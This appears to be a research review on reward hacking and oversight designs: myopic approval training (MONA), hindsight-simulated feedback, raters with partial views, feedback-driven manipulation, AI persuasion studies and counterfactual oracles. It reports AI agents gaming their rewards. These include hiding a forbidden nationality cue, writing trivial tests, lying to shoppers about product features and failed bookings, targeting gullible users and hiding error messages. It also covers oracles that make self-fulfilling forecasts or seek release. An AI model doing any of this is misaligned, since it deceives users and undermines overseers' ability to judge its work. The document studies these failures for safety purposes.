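Nationality drove the decisions, as it had under ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers changed it in the applications, the agent's results changed. The training was still myopic, since each step received only its own score. But the summary's score now depended on the outcome of the frozen model's decision, and that decision scored higher when it matched the applicant's nationality. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to such decisions.

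In the diagram, this adds a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval. The theorem required that no such path exist. Training was exactly as myopic as before, so this experiment separates the safeguard of limiting how far back credit is assigned from the safeguard of keeping the outcome out of the approval. Limiting credit doesn't help if the approval already includes the outcome.

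At the clinic, this would be like rating the assistant's work from Monday by having a temporary manager finish the week and then scoring the dashboard. If the assistant's notes lead the manager to assume the inspection has happened, the dashboard turns green and the notes get a high score, even though the manager doesn't want to deceive anyone.

A separate measurement suggests why the frozen model was enough. Farquhar and colleagues gave a frozen model the summaries from their original loan experiment and compared its score with that of the agent that wrote them. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model scored nearly as well as the agent, so the hack needed little cooperation between the two steps. Later in training, the agent found a better version of the hack that depended on making the decision itself. By contrast, a frozen model reading the MONA agent's summaries scored only about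 half as high as the MONA agent.

### Six ways to compute approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Approval depends more on the outcome further down the list:

| Source of the approval | At the clinic | What can earn approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task after this action | The owner asks whether the step would help if the owner ran the rest of the refit | Only steps the overseer could build on |
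| The overseer predicts the action's value if the agent carries on | The owner judges the step without seeing what the assistant does next | Steps whose benefit the overseer can see |
| A more powerful predictor makes the forecast | The owner asks a betting market how the refit will score | Also hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | The owner completes the refit and scores it | Also hacks that the overseer completes without realizing it |
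| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The assistant completes a simulated refit | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the real task, and the overseer repeats ordinary reinforcement learning's calculation | The assistant completes the real refit and the owner works backward from its score | Any hack that works |

Asking the overseer to predict how they would finish the task is very safe but restrictive, because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that asking the overseer to predict the action's value will often be better, and they describe the approval in their main experiments as this kind. The frozen model in the loan task shows what can go wrong when something other than the agent finishes the task.

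The safety advantage starts to weaken when the overseer relies on a more powerful predictor. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might forecast a high score because they noticed that a summary revealed nationality, and never mention that reason. If the agent itself finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much like those of ordinary reinforcement learning. With an imperfect simulator, MONA still gives no reward for hacks that depend on real-world features the simulator lacks. If the overseer replays the real task and copies the usual calculation, MONA is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and has no safety advantage.

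The market's place on this list seems to depend on how good the traders are. In the clinic table, a false entry scored 7 on Friday's dashboard and honest work scored 6. Traders who knew about the false entry would price it at 7 on Monday, and an owner who saw only the prices would approve it. A perfectly informed market would therefore reproduce Friday's scores before any work was done. Fixing the rating early helps only if the rating doesn't depend on a forecast of the outcome.

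But more foresight can also help. Filan pointed out that an overseer who can't foresee the high score has no reason to approve the setup for a hack, and one who foresees both the score and how the agent will get it can disapprove. The dangerous case is an overseer who correctly predicts the score but not how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this was unlikely for a person imagining what would happen next, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

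Filan's other example was an agent that sets up a company to pursue a stated target. An overseer may be confident that the company will hit the target without knowing how. Lindner accepted that approving the plan for that reason would make the approval depend on the expected outcome, and he had no general method for avoiding this.

The ordering remains mostly an argument. Farquhar and colleagues tested predicted value in all their tasks but tested a played-out result only in the loan task, and they left the rest to future work. (The case for showing evaluators simulated outcomes comes mainly from work on flattery, which is usually a single-step hack.)

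### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, because it isn't maximizing the total. It may also miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way.

Filan was less sure, because the human players who saw the move found it odd but took it seriously. He suggested training a Go program on approval based on a strong amateur's judgment of each position, to see how far the program could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and expected MONA to produce significantly superhuman systems in some areas because people can often recognize a good plan they wouldn't have thought of. Leike and colleagues relied on the same asymmetry in their case for reward modeling.

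There is a proof that MONA can at least match an expert. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the reward an expert policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onward. If the approval for an action is the expected value of $V_\pi$ in the next state, MONA picks the action that maximizes

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + E[V_\pi(s')],$$

which is the expected reward for taking action $a$ once and letting the expert finish. A standard theorem about improving policies then gives

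$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \geq V_\pi(s)$$

in every state. If the expert is optimal, so is MONA.

But this guarantee concerns the measured reward, which may be wrong. In the camera task, the policy with the highest measured reward blocks the camera. If the overseer computed approval from that policy's expected scores, the MONA agent would learn to block the camera too. The approval that guarantees the highest measured performance would therefore remove MONA's intended protection in this task.

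Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and more likely to find multi-step hacks, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. They also can't prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks, because the first move of a hack may happen to look good in the short term.

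MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the coding task, an agent could pass its tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, and that the penalty for long code was meant to prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks within a step are easier to detect, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead the evaluator and less time to reach situations that people don't understand. They acknowledge that this argument is pragmatic and depends on steps being short enough to evaluate accurately.

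The developers could have the clinic's owner approve the assistant's work every day instead of every week. A false entry on Thursday would then no longer add to the reward for Monday's request for permission. But the owner would have to give more ratings, and a message that immediately charmed the owner could still raise that day's rating. Lindner's rule was to use the longest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a very capable model, it would be hard to know how long that step is.

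Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still find and patch most reward hacks, and advised more monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety. The overseer of a myopic agent has to predict which actions will work, whereas in ordinary training the overseer can wait for the results and reward the actions that worked.

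Ngo also pointed out that any approval function can be turned into an ordinary reward function that favors the same behavior. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and define the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

An ordinary, far-sighted agent adds to this reward $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next state. If $M$ gives those later values, this added term cancels the subtracted one and the total is $M(s,a)$, so the far-sighted agent ranks the actions exactly as the myopic one does. If getting good approval requires long-term planning, both agents benefit from learning to plan.

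In Ngo's main example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the complete novel contains pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, is swayed by the imagined propaganda, and approves. Ngo argued that if the overseer can't predict the book in that much detail, it probably also can't supervise other plans that depend on details, such as building a rocket, where the choice of bolt matters months later.

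One answer is that the two kinds of training respond differently to mistakes, even if they agree when the scores are perfect. In the camera task, the designers mistakenly awarded a point for the second box instead of taking one away. Ordinary training passes that reward back to the earlier step of blocking the camera. If an overseer made the same mistake in a rating, it would encourage the agent to push in a second box when it could, but it wouldn't make blocking the camera more attractive. Rohin Shah, later a coauthor of the MONA paper, defended myopic training on similar grounds, arguing that small errors in approval are much less likely to encourage catastrophic behavior than small errors in reward.

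The conversion between approval and reward also assumes that the agent can't influence its own feedback. Ngo accepted that a far-sighted agent has more reason to look for chances to tamper with it, but doubted that agents would stumble on tampering during training if developers took basic precautions. He may be right about rewriting the training code, but his argument is less convincing when the agent's own work is part of the evaluation. In the coding task, the agent learned to write trivial tests under ordinary training without anyone suggesting them.

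Filan put the example of the book to Lindner, who agreed that a manipulative policy could be optimal under myopic training. But Lindner answered that training improves a model in small steps, and that little would push a model toward manipulation if it isn't already manipulative. Filan replied with the example of an AI that makes chemicals and accidentally produces one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and generous. If the overseer foresees giving a high rating later and approves now for that reason, the approval would reinforce each small move toward stronger chemicals.

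Lindner had no objection to that story, but thought it already let the outcome influence the approval. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Ngo's point that useful approval will have to reflect much of the outcome anyway. It is still disputed whether overseers can make forecasts good enough to train a capable agent but too coarse to reward manipulation. The main MONA experiments suggest that they can in short tasks. However, the tasks with language models had only two steps, and the models could already do much of the work. In the loan task, the approval gave no credit for a useful summary, and Lindner thought the agent wrote adequate ones partly because the applications were so short.

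Heath tried to make the camera task more realistic by replacing the answer key with a learned overseer. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task.

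That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to block a camera first, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath acknowledges this, and did not test the more outcome-dependent kinds of approval. Lindner told Filan that the original team had hoped for realistic demonstrations too, but had found it hard to train language models on longer tasks at the time.

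### What carries over to reward modeling

None of these experiments compares MONA with an agent trained on a learned model of human feedback. The ordinary agents received the same rewards for each step as the MONA agents, and those rewards came from fixed language models and automatic scoring. In the coding and loan tasks, the rewards included approval of the agent's first step, but the ordinary agents still learned to reward hack. So approval of individual steps didn't prevent reward hacking when training also credited those steps for later rewards.

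The results therefore favor myopic over far-sighted training more than they favor approval over reward modeling. If developers had a frozen reward model score each step and trained the agent on each step's score separately, Theorem 3.1 would apply as long as the reward model didn't see later states. Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is "kind of MONA already", because it typically optimizes one response at a time. The contrast in these experiments is more relevant when a reward-modeled agent takes many steps and training credits the early ones for the final score.

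The experiment with the frozen model applies more directly. In the clinic table, a frozen reward model was safer than hindsight approval because the assistant couldn't change the model by flattering the owner. The loan agent couldn't change its frozen model either, but it could still manipulate the scores by controlling the model's input. If developers compute approval by finishing the task and scoring the result with a frozen reward model, false entries in the outcome record can distort the approval too.

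The experiments provide much less evidence about evaluators that an agent can influence. No person rated anything during training, and the language models that did the rating stayed fixed. The agents could exploit those models' blind spots, but they couldn't wear down a rater's judgment over weeks, as the clinic's assistant might wear down the owner's.

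## Evaluators who can be misled before they score: the shopping-assistant experiments

MONA doesn't prevent flattery that works within a single step. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the evaluator the outcome before asking for a rating, which breaks MONA's main rule. In its experiments, shopping assistants trained on ratings given before the outcome learned to lie, while those trained on ratings given afterward mostly didn't.

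### A rating that contains a forecast

When a customer asks a store's chatbot about televisions, whether the advice helps or harms them depends largely on the television they go on to buy. If the store asks for a rating at the end of the conversation, the customer has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and most of what they know about the television came from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic.

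Liang and colleagues score each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the feature the customer needs scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item in the store divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

In one test case, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. Suppose the customer believes this and buys the cheaper of the two:

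| What the chatbot tells the customer | Utility the customer expects | Utility the customer gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No television here has 8K | 0 | 0 |
| Two of them have 8K | 1 | −1 |

If the rating follows the customer's expectation, training favors the lie. The customer doesn't have to be gullible, either. One who believes the claim with probability $q$ expects

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)(-1) = 2q - 1$$

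from buying, so they buy if $q$ is above 1/2 and otherwise leave with 0. The lie never earns a lower rating than the truth, unless customers mark down a chatbot they suspect of lying.

Liang and colleagues call the expected utility the foresight value and contrast it with a hindsight value. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the state of the world (such as the televisions' real features), and $EU(s,z)$ the utility that the customer's later decisions will bring on average. Then

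$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P^W}[EU(s,z)].$$

Here $b$ is what the customer believes about the world, and $P^W$ is what a separate world model predicts about it. The customer's state of mind appears in both formulas because advice is supposed to affect what people buy. In the foresight value, that state of mind also determines $b$, so the chatbot influences the customer's estimate of how well the purchase will go.

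### Why a simulated outcome can be enough

Collecting ratings after real outcomes would be slow and would expose real people to the results of bad advice. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the outcome, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A real or simulated customer talks to the assistant and makes a decision. The world model then generates a likely outcome, and the evaluator rates the assistant after seeing it.

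The world model can even be the same language model as the assistant, as long as its predictions about the world don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

The simulator can also make mistakes. Suppose it gets a television's resolution wrong with probability $e$, whatever the chatbot said. The lie about 8K then scores

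$$(1-e)(-1) + e \cdot 1 = 2e - 1$$

on average, which is below the honest answer's 0 as long as $e$ is below 1/2. A mediocre simulator is good enough in this example. But if the simulator reads the conversation and believes it, the lie scores 1, exactly as it did with immediate ratings.

Independence removes the assistant's reason to influence the simulator, but the assistant can still exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly assumes that every television of a certain brand has 8K, the assistant can learn to recommend that brand. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if an evaluator's training feedback contains errors like this one, which arise in a learnable way, a robustly capable agent will generalize in an undesirable way.

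The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues proved that if an evaluator sees $N$ steps of the future, the part they miss can change the difference between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and each reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees those steps accurately, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who reads a false record.

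### Training the assistants

The experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation was about three options, each with a price and eight other features. The assistant could see all the features, but the customer could not. Some features were listed as "not specified", which made it easy for the assistant to claim more than it knew.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are weak by current standards. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, supplied the outcomes and judged which of two stores had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each setting.

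They trained the assistant with two methods: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains it against a reward model fitted to the comparisons, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it directly on the comparisons without a reward model. In the main hindsight condition, which they call partial hindsight, the evaluator learned about the item the customer had bought but not the alternatives.

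These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have picked the assistant that harmed customers the most. With immediate ratings, PPO also did significantly more harm than DPO, presumably because it was better at finding whatever behavior earned high ratings. The weaker simulator made little difference, as the calculation above suggests.

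Training only on shopping conversations also changed how the models behaved on other tasks. On four hallucination tests from the TrustLLM benchmark, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

In each comparison, both assistants learned from the same kind of feedback by the same method. The experiment therefore tests the effect of when the evaluator gives the rating, and doesn't compare approval with reward modeling. In the clinic example, immediate ratings correspond to approval after the assistant's pitch, and hindsight ratings to the sealed-record case.

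### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each participant saw a list of items with hidden features and a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price, and then bought something or left. After rating the service from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The last column gives the rate of regret:

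| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

At the end of the conversation, people were about equally happy with both assistants. Their immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the one trained on immediate ratings. Training on those ratings had made them uninformative about that assistant's true utility.

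These results are fairly strong evidence that the two assistants treated people differently. They are weaker evidence about training on human ratings, because an AI judge supplied all the training feedback. Liang and colleagues compared the judge with 30 participants in each of ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority every time, but ten scenarios is a small sample. The purchases were also imaginary, and each depended on a single feature that was easy to check.

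Hindsight training has its own failure. Liang and colleagues give the example of a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The store had two suitable models, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and told the customer that nothing else met the requirement. The customer bought it. The scoring rule gives this purchase $770/950 = 0.81$, but the customer would learn only that the racks were adjustable, so would probably be satisfied.

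An evaluator who sees the result of one choice doesn't see what the alternatives would have led to. Similarly, people in the human study who bought nothing received no further information, so if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, their second rating would not have reflected that.

### Why MONA's developers disagree

Farquhar and colleagues replied in the MONA paper that this work addresses sycophancy, a single-step reward hack in which a model tells people what they want to hear. They were more worried about multi-step hacks, which hindsight feedback can encourage. For future superhuman models, they think it will be safer to keep outcomes out of the ratings and deal with sycophancy by other means, such as scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided).

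Their evidence is the loan experiment, in which hacking returned once a frozen model's decision determined the approval. But that experiment is more like the shopping experiment than the disagreement suggests. The frozen model acted on the agent's summary, just as a customer acts on the chatbot's advice. Neither agent could change the facts behind its score, because the products' features and the correct loan decisions were fixed in advance.

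A high score meant different things in these two experiments. In the shopping task, it meant a suitable television at a low price, which the customer wanted more or less however the chatbot brought it about. In the loan task, the "correct" decisions followed the applicant's nationality, so the score rewarded a method that the designers had ruled out. The loan experiment therefore shows that hindsight can reward any method that produces the right outcome, including a forbidden one, but it doesn't show an agent tampering with the record.

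The argument about tampering depends more on the length of the task. The shopping assistant's job ended when the customer decided, so it had no later step to prepare for. The clinic's assistant works for months and updates the dashboard itself, so a delayed rating gives it time to change what the owner will see.

A simulator would help the clinic's owner only if its facts came from a source other than the assistant. That was easy in the shopping experiment because the table of television features existed before the conversation began. For a half-finished building, the assistant may be the only source for much of what the simulator needs to know. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt doesn't help if the simulator relies on a building log that the assistant wrote.

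The evaluators also based their forecasts on different information. In MONA's coding task, the rater could read the tests and judge for itself whether they were valid. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiments knew only what the chatbot told them about the products' features. MONA's good results therefore come from evaluators with an independent basis for judgment, which the shoppers almost entirely lacked.

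Liang and colleagues are right when the assistant can shape the evaluator's forecast but not the outcome record, and when it doesn't matter how the assistant achieves a good outcome. This is most likely in short tasks where someone else holds the facts. Farquhar and colleagues are right when the evaluator can forecast independently, and when the agent has enough steps to alter the record or can reach a good outcome by a method the evaluator would reject. If the assistant controls both the forecast and the record, changing when the evaluator gives the rating doesn't solve the problem.

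### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even an accurate record can mislead an evaluator if it is incomplete. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training on human feedback produces when raters see only part of what the agent did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about one of the programs, the rater must guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the assistant learns to hide errors.

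A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. In a second example, successful installations leave no message unless the assistant turns on a detailed log, which the rater doesn't want to read. If the rater tends to assume that a missing message means the assistant skipped the work, the assistant learns to produce the detailed log anyway.

Lang and colleagues proved that these are the two general ways for such training to go wrong. Let $G$ be the true value of what happened and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the rater infers from the part they see. The rater's overestimate and underestimate are

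$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

Take an agent that does as well as possible by the rater's inferred values but not by the true ones, and compare it with one that does as well as possible by the true values but not by the inferred ones. If the state of the world fully determines what the rater sees, the first agent must do at least one of two things:

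- It increases the average overestimate while looking better to the rater, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.
- It reduces the average underestimate at a real cost, which they call overjustification.

Liang and colleagues distinguish this problem from their own, since their shoppers mispredict the future, while these raters misjudge what has already happened. Hindsight corrects mispredictions, but it can expose the evaluator to misjudging the past. The owner who relies on Friday's dashboard instead of Monday's forecast is in the same position as Lang and colleagues' raters, or a somewhat worse one, because their theory assumes that the agent can't write the observations directly.

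One possible correction is to give the training algorithm the rater's beliefs about what they can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. The correction produced the best behavior in three of them, once by luck. It requires knowing the rater's beliefs fairly accurately, which would be difficult with real people.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback would teach an assistant to mislead the users who rate it. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted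 the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Mixing in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy-style conversations.

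When only 2% of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the assistant also learned to identify them from their background information and gave it only to them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Testing the clinic's assistant on skeptical owners would therefore reveal little about how it treats gullible ones. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

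These conversations had only one or two turns, so a limit like MONA's on how far back credit goes would have changed little. Ratings given after an outcome can also mislead if users have seen only part of it. In another of the experiments, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it saw only the pleasant first part of the outcome and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and their results are mainly of historical interest now, since both the assistant and the simulated users were small models from 2024.

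### How far current models can move a person

Recent experiments have measured AI persuasion on real people, with results that seem to conflict. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds by text. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a fundraising test where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

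The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of false claims made by a partner, AI or human, had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied.

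This is discouraging for an owner who approves proposals in advance, because a long list of claims may persuade them whether or not the claims are true. It also suggests the simple precaution of limiting how much the assistant can write. That would reduce its influence without removing it, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a well-prepared debater. The choice of model matters too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but that some were considerably more persuasive than others.

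Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

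One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the topic. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people who received the covert arguments was still just 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as people whose conversations offered few, but were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

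Both studies show that a conversation devoted to persuasion works. Their results conflict only if we assume such conversations are common. Most chatbot users rarely have them, but an owner who has to approve the assistant's proposals reads an argument for a particular action every time. The pitch in the clinic example is therefore similar to the open conversation, and a month of passing remarks that inspections are a formality is closer to the covert one.

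On this evidence, MONA protects against the weaker kind of influence, which builds up over many ratings, but not against the stronger kind, which is the agent's pitch for its current proposal. Hindsight ratings protect against the stronger kind when the pitch makes claims about facts that someone can check.

Slow influence may still be a concern. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and didn't train it on whether people changed their minds, whereas the training Williams and colleagues used would reward whatever worked. But people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a cautious owner might notice something. Both recent studies also measured the views or donations of ordinary members of the public, and a professional judging work in their own field may be harder to influence.

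Persuasion also fades, so a delay between the pitch and the rating may help even when the evaluator can't be shown an outcome. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect may fade slowly at first. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media shifted people's views of it by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If influence on opinions about building work fades at a similar rate, about 60% of it would remain for an owner who waited three weeks before rating a proposal.

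## Counterfactual oracles: scoring answers that nobody reads

Unlike the shopping assistants, which could change what a customer believed about a television but not the television itself, an AI system that publishes forecasts can change the outcome it is forecasting. If a respected system predicts a bank run, depositors may withdraw their money and cause one. The counterfactual oracle is a design for scoring forecasts against real outcomes without rewarding that kind of influence.

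In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Oracles are appealing because they can affect the world only through their answers, but those answers may still do harm if people act on them.

### How a forecast can earn its own reward

Developers would normally score an oracle by comparing its answer with what happened. Once people read the answer, this creates the path

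$$\text{answer} \to \text{state of the world} \to \text{reward},$$

so the oracle can have a control incentive on the state of the world. It may gain by making a self-fulfilling prediction, like the earlier forecast of a company's bankruptcy.

Forecasters are usually kept honest with a proper scoring rule, under which the best answer is the forecaster's true expectation. An example is $-(F-o)^2$, where $F$ is the outcome and $o$ the forecast. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed how it fails otherwise. In their example, a newspaper's AI announces a probability $p$ of a bank run, and readers' reactions change the true probability to

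$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Three forecasts come exactly true once people have read them: 10%, 60% and 90%. But none of them earns the best score. Counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, the expected squared errors are:

| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

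The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly wrong, but publishing it makes the outcome so predictable that the error is small. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never one that stays accurate after publication, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

An oracle may exaggerate even when the honest forecast would have stayed correct. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a model in which the true probability moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the forecast. Suppose the fraction is a quarter and the probability starts at 70%. A forecast of 70% changes nothing and is correct. But a forecast of 80% moves the probability to 72.5% and has a lower expected squared error, 0.205 instead of 0.210.

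Better scoring rules help only in some cases. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that comes true, as long as the forecast's influence is bounded. They also proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan suggests paying the forecaster a flat fee and penalizing misreports found by audits, but notes that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way.

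### Hiding answers at random

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, kept the ordinary scoring rule and changed which answers receive a score. They assumed, as a worst case, that some possible output would persuade people to release the oracle from confinement, that the oracle could find that output, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then choose that output whatever the question. Developers could remove the motive by always shutting the oracle down, unrewarded, before anyone read its answer, but it would then have no reason to give a good answer.

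The counterfactual oracle combines shutdown with occasional scoring:

1. Somebody asks for the value of $F$, such as a company's stock price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer $o$.
3. With some small probability, an erasure event $E$ occurs, which hides the answer from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.
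5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome, scores the answer against it and ends the episode.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule and $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 otherwise.

A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for a message that persuades people to release it, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people read its answer. The oracle has to answer without knowing whether people will read the answer. If it knew they would, it would have no incentive to be accurate. The argument also assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automated scoring, and the design can fail if that assumption is false.

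### Why the best answer is the unread outcome

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of an erasure. The oracle's expected reward is

$$E[I_E \cdot S(F,o)] = \varepsilon \cdot E[S(F,o) \mid E].$$

Since $\varepsilon$ multiplies every answer's reward equally, it doesn't affect which answer is best. Only the outcome in the erasure case matters, and its expected value is $\mu = E(F \mid E)$. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so $\mu$ is the same whatever the oracle says.

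Armstrong and O'Rourke use scoring rules of the form

$$S_g(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o),$$

where $g$ is a strictly convex function, meaning that it curves upward. The expected score is $g(o) + (\mu - o)\,g'(o)$. If $g$ has a positive second derivative, the slope of this expression is

$$g'(o) + (\mu-o)\,g''(o) - g'(o) = (\mu - o)\,g''(o).$$

The slope is positive when $o$ is below $\mu$ and negative when $o$ is above it, so the best answer is $o = \mu = E(F \mid E)$. The oracle therefore reports the expected outcome if nobody reads its answer.

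For example, $g(o) = o^2$ gives the rule $2oF - o^2$, which equals $-(F-o)^2 + F^2$. The extra $F^2$ makes no difference here because a hidden answer can't change $F$, but it would matter a lot if people read the answer first.

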